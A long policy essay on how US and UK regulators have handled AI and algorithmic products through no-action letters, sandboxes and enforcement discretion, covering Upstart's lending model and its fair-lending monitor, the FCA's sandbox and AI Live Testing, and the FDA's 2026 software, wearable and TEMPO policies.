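In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, which concluded that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. A Senate review published by Senator Warren's office urged the CFPB to end the letter and not renew it.

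The CFPB renewed Upstart's no-action letter on 30 November 2020 for another three years. In the new letter, the Bureau itself now promised not to bring discrimination cases over the model, and it extended that promise to its powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to Orrick's *CFPB issues automated underwriting NAL to Fintech* (2020). Cadwalader's *CFPB issues no-action letter to lending platform's AI-driven underwriting model* lists the new conditions, which included testing the model for adverse impact and researching less discriminatory alternatives.

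Upstart also had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022 it told the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to have the letter expire early, on 30 May (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). The CFPB treated this as a request to terminate the letter and ended it on 8 June.

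Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that Upstart also cited changing priorities at the CFPB. By then the CFPB was less supportive of no-action letters and described this one as having "immunized" Upstart.

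Both sides had reasonable positions. The CFPB had made its promise about the model as described to it, and could hardly extend that promise to hundreds of thousands of new loans without knowing what had changed. Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in six years, and a lender that updates slowly in a changing economy misprices its loans. Upstart lost little by leaving, because it gave up only the promise and could go on lending under the same law as its competitors. After Upstart left, the CFPB no longer received the reports that had come with the promise.

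### The outside monitor

A private agreement produced a more detailed record. After the *Educational Redlining* report, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, took their concerns to Upstart. On 1 December 2020, the day after the CFPB renewed its letter, the three agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm would test the model for adverse impact and look for alternatives that kept its predictive power (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

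Before the testing began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' average income. It had also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for colleges of that type, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

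The monitor tested the model in two ways. It first looked for close proxies, which are variables that were useful to the model solely or largely because they correlated with race, sex, national origin or age. It found no good evidence of any. However, a machine-learning model also combines variables internally, and the monitor's method could not check those combinations.

The monitor then compared approval rates, treating an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 as a meaningful gap. That is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb that US employment regulators use. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still below it a year later. Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates in early 2022, but the gaps were not large enough to cross the threshold. The gaps in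 interest rates were small.

The monitor stressed that an approval gap does not by itself prove a violation, and that it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models. In a statement quoted by National Mortgage News, Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality, which also affects credit scores.

The monitor also trained many alternative models with different variables and settings. It compared them using Upstart's own measure of error, whose scale is confidential, and focused on two of the models.

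| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error compared with Upstart's model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Monitor's conclusion | Would probably have recommended it | Would not have recommended it |

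Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its direct income while its partners bore the loss. Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model is exactly right about every borrower, which the monitor knew was false.

Upstart's training data contain only people who received loans, so if an earlier version of the model wrongly refused someone who would have repaid, no record of the mistake exists. The monitor found signs that the model overestimated defaults, which makes such mistakes more likely, but tests on past loans cannot count them.

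Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished, so it never had to decide on Model 2. The monitor instead recommended a method for Upstart to apply to future versions.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the standard for deciding when an alternative model is accurate enough. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes how three years of work ended in an impasse on this point.

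The disagreement is partly statistical. Upstart estimates a model's error by splitting its loan data into batches, training the model on all but one, testing it on the remaining batch, and repeating this for each batch. As an invented example, suppose the current model's errors on five batches are 470, 485, 500, 515 and 530 points, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The average errors are 500 and 505.

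The monitor would point out that the current model's average error is itself uncertain. Its standard error, the spread of the five scores divided by the square root of five, is about 11 points. A lender that uses a model knowing its error could easily be 511 cannot convincingly reject another for having an average error of 505. In Upstart's case, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points, so it considered Model 2 acceptable and Model 4 too inaccurate.

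Upstart would point out that the alternative model did worse on all five batches. Some batches are harder to predict than others, but equally so for both models, so comparing the models batch by batch removes that noise and shows a clear loss of accuracy. The company also argued that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors, who will take their money elsewhere if its predictions get worse.

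Upstart's test is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. The monitor was asking whether the difference is big enough to matter, and its range answers that imperfectly because it shrinks as a lender tests on more batches. With the 15 batches Upstart normally uses, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have fallen inside it. Upstart also generally replaces its model when a new one is better by at least one point, which suggests that small differences are worth money to it.

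But a strict standard of equal accuracy would rule out almost any alternative, because Upstart has tuned its model to do as well as possible on this one measure. The monitor warned that under such a standard lenders would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that their testing could become "window-dressing". It had also compared an alternative with a baseline model on loans made after the training period, and the alternative's disadvantage fell from 8.9 points to 0.4, although its design had benefited somewhat from later data. The monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart.

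Upstart proposed a different remedy, a special purpose credit programme. US law lets lenders design such programmes for disadvantaged groups, and Upstart's programme would have offered lower rates based on the applicant's neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups took no view on its merits but declined to work on or endorse it.

### Credit rules in late 2026

Upstart, the advocacy groups and the monitor all asked regulators to publish guidance on testing lending models, including when a lender should adopt a less discriminatory one. The CFPB partly addressed this through its inspections. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at certain credit card lenders and directed those lenders to search for less discriminatory models. But the CFPB never defined how accurate an alternative model had to be.

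On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The rule deletes language on the "effects test" that had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. HousingWire reports that the Bureau received roughly 64,500 comments. The final rule left the proposal largely unchanged, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

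The evidence from Upstart does not seem to have shaped this rule or any other. The CFPB based its change on its reading of the statute, after a 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their work. Data on how many people an AI model approves, or on the trade-offs of a fairer model, cannot show what Congress meant in the 1970s. The monitor's reports had more influence outside government, where researchers and advocacy groups cited them. The monitor also knew of companies that had used the reports to improve their own testing.

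The letters through which the CFPB first got its data also fell out of use after the Bureau withdrew its policies on them in 2022 and again in 2025.

Lenders still may not use race or a close proxy for it, and they must still explain refusals to applicants. Disparate impact is a new grey zone for them because courts may not accept the Bureau's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit. If the plaintiffs win, lenders that stopped looking for fairer models could face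 claims over loans they refused in the meantime.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The remedy Upstart proposed has also become harder to use. The April rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, and in June the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to offer them (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*).

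## The UK financial regulator's sandbox and its live testing of AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened a regulatory sandbox in June 2016 and still runs it, whereas the CFPB dropped its no-action letters twice between 2022 and 2025. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea to Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. Regulators around the world copied the scheme, and versions now exist in the EU's AI Act and in Utah.

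AI was a minor theme at first. The most common technology in the first year was distributed ledgers, which underlie cryptocurrencies. According to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), 37% of applications now involve AI, up from 31% in 2025.

### Getting in

An applicant must serve the UK financial market, offer something genuinely new, promise an identifiable benefit to consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to start. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* count it against a firm if its product fits the existing rules easily or if the firm already has an FCA supervisor who could answer its question. The FCA also discourages firms that are "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement", and Payactiv seemed to be using its CFPB approval as an endorsement.

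Under the timetable in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff screen an application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials decides within another eight to 12. Firms that fail the first screening get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A successful firm spends about four weeks preparing with a case officer and then normally tests for around six months. The whole process takes nine or ten months from application to the end of the test, plus any time needed to obtain a licence. The firm must send the FCA a final report within three months of finishing the test. Firms could apply only in fixed windows until 2021, when the FCA opened the sandbox all year round after a review of British fintech recommended it, according to King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*.

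### Which rules can bend

A firm that carries on a regulated activity in the UK needs the FCA's authorisation or registration, even in the sandbox. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* describes the scheme as "not regulatory exempt" and lists the tools available.

| Tool | What the firm gets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | A licence to do only what the testing plan describes | The firm must still meet licensing conditions, in proportion to the test |
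| Waiver | Relief from an FCA rule that is too burdensome for the test | The FCA cannot waive national or international law |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's reading of its rules for this test | It covers only the test described |
| No enforcement action letter | A promise of no disciplinary action during the test | The firm remains liable to its customers |
| Informal steer | An early view of how the rules might apply | The firm relies on it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind |

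The FCA's letter resembles the one that Upstart received. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the FCA paper that set out the scheme's design, cites the CFPB's policy as similar. But the FCA offers a letter only where guidance or a waiver isn't suitable, and in the first year it mostly used restricted authorisation. Most sandbox start-ups were therefore not operating in a legal grey zone, because they held a licence, with restrictions.

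The FCA could not waive the capital requirements for underwriting insurance or running a trading venue, which start-ups can rarely meet. Many would-be insurers could only sell policies underwritten by an established company. Some banks also refused to open accounts for sandbox firms, a problem the FCA could not fix with a waiver. Research described in Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* found that most firms considered authorisation daunting.

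Customers also keep their protection. The 2015 paper considered letting firms test on people who had given informed consent, as in a drug trial, but under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. Ordinary consumers can always complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and they have access to a compensation scheme if the firm fails.

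### Two tests, step by step

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes some firms' tests in enough detail to follow, but it does not name the firms.

One firm promised people moving house that it would sell their old home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value, free of interest. The danger was that too many homes would fail to sell at once. If, hypothetically, five of 20 homes worth £300,000 each did not sell, the firm would have to lend 5 × £285,000, or £1.425 million. The FCA therefore made the firm hold more capital than usually required, to cover its promises on unsold homes. Like every participant, the firm also needed an exit plan so that it could stop the test at any point with little harm to customers.

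Demand was higher than the firm had expected, and it tried several prices before settling on one that gave customers better value. The firm had set out to test how many homes would sell within 90 days, a figure that would show how much capital such a business needs, but the FCA's account does not include it.

The tests of automated financial advice are closer to AI. In one, a customer filled in an online questionnaire and the software immediately produced a report recommending what to do. The customer was told not to act until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable, which gave a qualified adviser time to check it. In another, an adviser sat in and corrected the recommendation before the client received it, and the firm could then adjust its algorithm.

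Having advisers review the software's recommendations protects the customer and also provides evidence about the software, because each correction counts as a software error. If advisers changed 12 of 400 recommendations, the software's error rate would be 3%, plus any errors the advisers missed. Interventions by Tesla's safety monitors in Austin would be just as informative if Tesla published them.

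### What a small test can miss

The FCA wants each test to be small enough to limit harm and big enough to produce statistically relevant data. Those aims conflict when the harm is rare. If 500 customers use a product and none suffers a serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three (3 ÷ 500). At that rate, 600 people would suffer a serious loss if the firm then signed up 100,000 customers.

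A six-month test is also too short to reveal some harms. A payment that goes astray shows up within days, but a customer who receives bad pension advice may not find out for decades. Such tests are good at catching frequent failures that appear quickly and at showing whether anybody wants the product.

Outsiders also learn less than the FCA does, because it keeps proposals confidential and shares information externally only with the firm's consent or when the law compels it to. It has published anonymous summaries, but a researcher could not use them to count the customers who have lost money across all the tests so far.

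### Studies of whether it works

The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first year, and 41 of the 50 reached testing. About three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, and around 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed received investment during or after the test. Raconteur, a business magazine, later reported that start-ups in the first cohort had raised £135 million in equity and that 80% of firms were still operating. None of these figures has a comparison group, so they cannot show how the same firms would have done without the sandbox.

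A better estimate comes from a study by the economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, which compared sandbox firms with matched firms outside the sandbox. Sandbox firms were 50% more likely to raise funding and raised 15% more on average, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report*. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* publication describes the study as independent.

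The FCA picks the firms, which makes it hard to measure the sandbox's effect on fundraising. Suppose 150 firms apply, half of them strong and half weak. Suppose also that 60% of strong firms and 20% of weak ones will raise money whatever the FCA does. The FCA admits 40 strong firms and 10 weak ones. Of the 50 firms admitted, 26 raise money (52%), compared with 34 of the 100 rejected (34%). Admitted firms are about 50% more likely to raise money, even though the sandbox has changed nothing.

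Matching solves this only if researchers have the information the panel used. They can match firms by age, sector and earlier funding, but probably not by the quality of a testing plan in a confidential application. It would be fairer to compare firms admitted early with firms admitted a year later, over the period before the later group enters, because both have passed the same panel.

I find it plausible that the sandbox helps firms raise money, since investors are reluctant to back a fintech company without a licence.

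But the money a firm raises reflects what investors think of it, and a product can be legal and profitable without being good for the people who buy it. The funding figures don't cover complaints, losses or unsuitable sales.

Some individual tests did measure benefits to customers. In one, a large firm and a fintech company analysed people's spending to suggest when they could move money into savings, and participants saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable control group. Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. The FCA chose these examples itself. *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), which has a chapter on consumer outcomes, is also the FCA's assessment of its own scheme.

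Ahern cites Hilary Allen, an American law professor and prominent critic of sandboxes, for the point that there is little empirical research on whether they work. Ahern adds that a regulator that promotes innovation may find it harder to police the innovators, and that a sandbox uses a lot of staff time to help a few chosen firms. Policymakers surveyed by the World Bank gave mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition.

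Defenders of the sandbox can fairly argue that it protects customers who take part in a test, because a firm outside it would probably have launched without an adviser checking each recommendation or extra capital behind its promises. Allen's point about evidence still holds, because nobody has shown that customers fare better with sandbox firms than with others once the tests end and the caps are lifted.

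### Existing principles instead of AI rules

The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI. It relies mainly on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. Both apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a bank, unlike a carmaker whose driving software may fall outside any US federal standard, cannot argue that no rule covers its chatbot.

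The drawback is that firms have to work out for themselves what the principles require. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records the doubts of 67 respondents, 15 of them regulated firms. They asked whether a model needs 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it must match a human or do much better. Upstart and its monitor disagreed over a similar question. Some said that executives hold back because nobody has defined the "reasonable steps" that would protect them if an AI system went wrong. Others complained that suppliers may refuse to disclose a model's known biases or margins of error, leaving the firm unable to explain its own decisions.

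### AI Live Testing

Many respondents reported that AI pilots worked technically but never reached customers, partly because of this uncertainty. In April 2025, the FCA proposed AI Live Testing to help such projects reach customers. The sandbox mostly helps new firms get a licence, whereas many participants in AI Live Testing are established companies that want to know whether an AI system is good enough to use.

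| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | July to September 2025 | January to March 2026 |
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Participants | Include NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl | Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome |
| Uses | Include debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, and spending and saving decisions | Include investment guidance, credit score information, payments by AI agents and money-laundering checks |

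Participants get tailored guidance from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. In return, they have to let the FCA examine their systems. *Live Updates*, an automated digest of regulatory news and so a weak source, reports that applicants should document the model, its context and risks, governance, human oversight, evaluation and controls. It describes three phases, in which the FCA learns about the system, checks the firm's framework for managing it, and then tests the system. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the second cohort's trials involve real customers.

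Respondents wanted this work kept separate from ordinary supervision. Firms will reveal more about a model's failures if the information can't be used against them, but a regulator that learns of serious harm to customers can hardly ignore it.

The FCA has not yet published an evaluation, but it says testing will end by the close of 2026 and a report will follow in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026). Its guidance *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, already draws some of its examples of good and poor practice from AI Live Testing. Upstart's reports to the CFPB never led to comparable guidance.

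### The argument in 2026

At the start of 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) links the MPs' criticism of regulators to the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA launched in January and published in July.

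The review made seven recommendations but did not call for an AI rulebook. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it found that the existing framework offers a "credible foundation". A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime would stay as they are, with some clarification likely. Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, still saw a significant move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions.

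The October guidance met the committee's deadline. It covers vulnerable customers, accountability and operational resilience, and explains the existing rules through examples. TheCityUK, which represents financial services firms, told the review that its members disagreed about how much explanation they wanted. Some would welcome non-binding scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

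Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow. How alarming that is depends on how many companies the FCA examined. Although the FCA has decided not to write AI rules, it can still punish firms under its general principles.

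Those principles bind each firm separately, which leaves gaps. If many banks depend on the same AI model, for example, a single fault can affect all of them even when each has met its own duties. HSF Kramer reports that the Mills Review considered such shared dependencies the most significant change to monitor.

The other gap concerns companies that the FCA does not regulate. In November 2026 the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulated business and its senior managers remain responsible under the rules. An executive can therefore be accountable for a model whose maker will not explain how it works. In response to the Mills Review, the FCA promised to review within three to six months which activities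 need its authorisation. This could bring some of those makers under its rules.

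## The US Food and Drug Administration's policy of not enforcing: software, wearables and laboratory tests

The makers of AI models are mostly outside the rules of Britain's financial regulator. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA already has authority over much medical software but has chosen not to use it in full. In 2026 the agency extended this policy to more software for doctors and more wearables, and began a pilot in which selected firms can sell devices that it has not authorised. It has gone longest without enforcing its rules on tests that laboratories make for their own use, which it left alone for almost half a century. When it tried to start regulating them, a court stopped it.

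### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker sells it. Many low-risk devices can go on sale without the FDA's permission. For most others, the maker files a notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

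Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as well as clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The FDA explains these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
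2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a single blood glucose result from a patient's file and lists treatment options can meet all four criteria. A program that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the first criterion, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling.

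To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, which data they used, and what is missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning. The agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, which may lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. The law therefore depends on a person paying attention, much as it does for Tesla's supervised driving software.

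Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals is still a device, a category that formally includes many health chatbots. But Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about general tools like ChatGPT that simply provide information.

### One recommendation instead of a list

Until 2026 the FDA held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a doctor a score for a patient's risk of a specific disease, or one specific answer instead of a list of options. According to Covington, many people thought the agency had gone further than Congress intended.

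The FDA issued its new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, but the agency now tolerates it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria. The FDA does not define that term but gives pairs of examples, including these.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates |
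|---|---|
| Predicting future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommending one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions | Doing so while also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafting a report with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analysing the image to produce the findings |
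| Assigning a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Doing so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements |

The examples sensibly distinguish slow decisions from urgent ones, and written findings from raw images, but they leave many cases in between unclear. For example, a developer whose software predicts heart attacks over the next month cannot tell from the guidance which category it belongs in.

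A good argument for the change is that, under the old policy, a developer could stay outside the device rules by adding options to the list, even poor ones. For example, showing a doctor two unsuitable antibiotics beside the right one doesn't help them treat an infection.

The difficulty is that the software rules out the other options as unsuitable before the doctor sees anything. In one of the FDA's examples, software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose that means the alternatives have a combined chance of 5%. Among 10,000 such patients, 500 would have something else. If doctors noticed 400 of these errors, 100 patients would leave with the wrong diagnosis. A ranked list might have prompted doctors to catch 450, or it might have made no difference, because doctors stop reading lists when the first item is nearly always right.

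Hospitals could measure this, but the FDA does not require it. Its policy of not enforcing covers all the device rules, including the duty to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The agency has therefore given up its main routine source of evidence about whether the policy is safe.

The legal form also matters to developers. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) wonder why the FDA did not read the third criterion more broadly. They write that a broader reading would have the same result for developers, but a policy of not enforcing lets the agency start enforcing if it sees the need.

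The FDA issued this guidance and a companion document on wellness products without asking for public comment first. Gonzalez and Newberger call that unusual for changes of this size. The agency's rules normally call for a draft and a comment period before it issues significant guidance, but the agency can skip both when consultation would not be feasible or appropriate. People can still send comments, but the FDA may not act on them until it next revises the documents.

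### Whoop's blood-pressure feature

Whoop, a Boston company that sells a screenless fitness band, offers a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. It estimates the wearer's blood pressure once a day from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Whoop introduced the feature in 2025 without FDA authorisation because the company considered it a wellness product.

FDA officials met Whoop twice in May 2025 and disagreed that its blood pressure feature was a wellness product. In their warning letter of 14 July, the FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), they wrote that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high and low blood pressure, so no disclaimer could make the feature a wellness product. They cited its green, yellow and orange gauge and Whoop's advertising of "medical-grade health & performance insights". They also said the feature was not low-risk, because a falsely low reading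 might reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then blame a high reading at the doctor's surgery on nerves. High blood pressure often has no symptoms and, if untreated, can lead to a stroke or heart attack.

Whoop had already told the agency that it would keep selling the feature. A month after the letter, the company publicly refused to disable it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

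The FDA's case and Whoop's each had a weak point. Karow (2026) writes in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA's theory would make bathroom scales medical devices, since weight is inherently associated with obesity. But she also notes that Whoop sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical devices. This gave the feature the credibility of a medical product while Whoop denied that it was one. She expected Whoop's lobbying of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, to fail, and admits she was wrong.

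The companion guidance of 6 January 2026 reversed the agency's position. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a wearable that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation can count as a wellness product if it does not pierce the skin, claim to diagnose or manage a disease, substitute for an authorised device or prompt specific medical action. If its readings look like clinical ones, the maker must also have validated them, and its own testing can be enough. One of the FDA's examples, a wrist-worn band that tracks sleep and recovery and estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor, closely matches Whoop's product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls the change a "notable course correction".

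The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), stating that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". The letter does not say that the feature falls outside the definition of a device, and it covers no other product or later change. In effect, Whoop received a no-action letter after launching its product and refusing to withdraw it. The modifications seem modest. A Whoop spokesperson told MedTech Dive that they included moving the boundaries on the dial so that it would not appear to classify blood pressure clinically. Karow found that by January the company had also dropped its references to "medical" or "clinical" grade.

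Other firms went to the FDA first. In 2025 it cleared Aktiia's blood-pressure monitor and an Apple feature that warns of possible hypertension. Clearance still benefits both companies because it lets them make medical claims that Whoop cannot. Smaller companies may have more reason to feel unfairly treated. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device makers, say that cautious firms used to ask the FDA about products similar to those of large technology companies, and the FDA told them that their products were devices. As with Zoox and Tesla, the companies that asked could end up worse off than those that didn't.

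The new policy also leaves design questions open. The FDA lets a wearable suggest that the user see a professional when readings fall outside a range "appropriate for general wellness use", but the notice may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or rely on a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger ask how a company should choose such a range, and expect that telling users to see a doctor without saying why will confuse them. The agency also did not settle whether a coloured gauge, which it had objected to in Whoop's case, is acceptable.

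### False reassurance, in numbers

The wellness label does not reduce the danger the FDA described in its warning letter, because a falsely low reading still reassures the wearer. Whether such a feature does more good than harm depends on how often it misses high blood pressure and how people respond to the result.

Take 10,000 wearers who have high blood pressure and don't know it, and suppose that 20% of them would have got a diagnosis within a year anyway. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that half of those the band alerts go to a doctor, but only 5% of those it reassures do. If the band catches 60% of cases, 3,000 alerted wearers and 200 reassured ones get a diagnosis, a total of 3,200 instead of 2,000. If it catches only 20%, the figures are 1,000 and 400, a total of 1,400, and the band has left people worse off. With *s* for the share of cases it catches, the break-even point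 is

0.5*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.2, so *s* = 1/3

A real band could fall on either side. The weaker the wording of the notice, the fewer people will act on it, and the more accurate the band has to be. The FDA requires validated values but does not require makers to submit or publish their tests. It also states that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, which buyers are unlikely to know. The agency does not intend to enforce registration, quality or injury-reporting duties for covered products, so it may not have a list of them.

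### TEMPO: discretion in return for data

The FDA asks more of manufacturers in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which it announced in December 2025. A manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while the manufacturer collects data on how its device performs in ordinary care. The pilot works only in combination with ACCESS, a new payment scheme in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

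The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out who can take part. The manufacturer must be based in the United States, and its device must be for outpatients under a clinician's supervision and pose no serious risk. It must also aim to improve outcomes for a condition in one of four areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic risk, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as diabetes
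- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression or anxiety

The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area. It began accepting statements of interest on 2 January 2026 and sent its first follow-up questions in March. It may ask a candidate for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients. It may also ask for a plan to monitor risks, performance goals with a statistical analysis plan, and interim reports on harms and progress, for example every six months. The FDA expects participants to eventually apply for ordinary authorisation using the data they have gathered, and says it will discuss the timetable with each one. A participant that offers the device outside ACCESS loses the protection.

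The FDA may choose not to enforce some rules that protect the people who supply the data. A manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce the requirements for informed consent and ethics board review, both of which patients can expect in an ordinary study of an unauthorised device. The agency will decide case by case, and according to FDA training material, the scope of its discretion may depend on cautions in the labelling and on records that the manufacturer keeps.

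For manufacturers, much of the value is commercial. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) points out that a participant could charge for a device that would otherwise be under investigation, but adds that many digital health studies face few formal requirements anyway and that the discretion may be temporary. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not fixed how much evidence it wants or how long the discretion lasts, and can narrow or withdraw it if safety concerns arise or a firm misses its milestones.

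On 22 July 2026 the FDA named Dexcom, which makes continuous glucose monitors, as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot. The Dexcom Glucose Health Program gives patients and clinicians glucose data, tailored guidance and what the company calls AI insights. Dexcom intends it to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and says it may help people with prediabetes lower their blood sugar. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether selected devices work for these uses.

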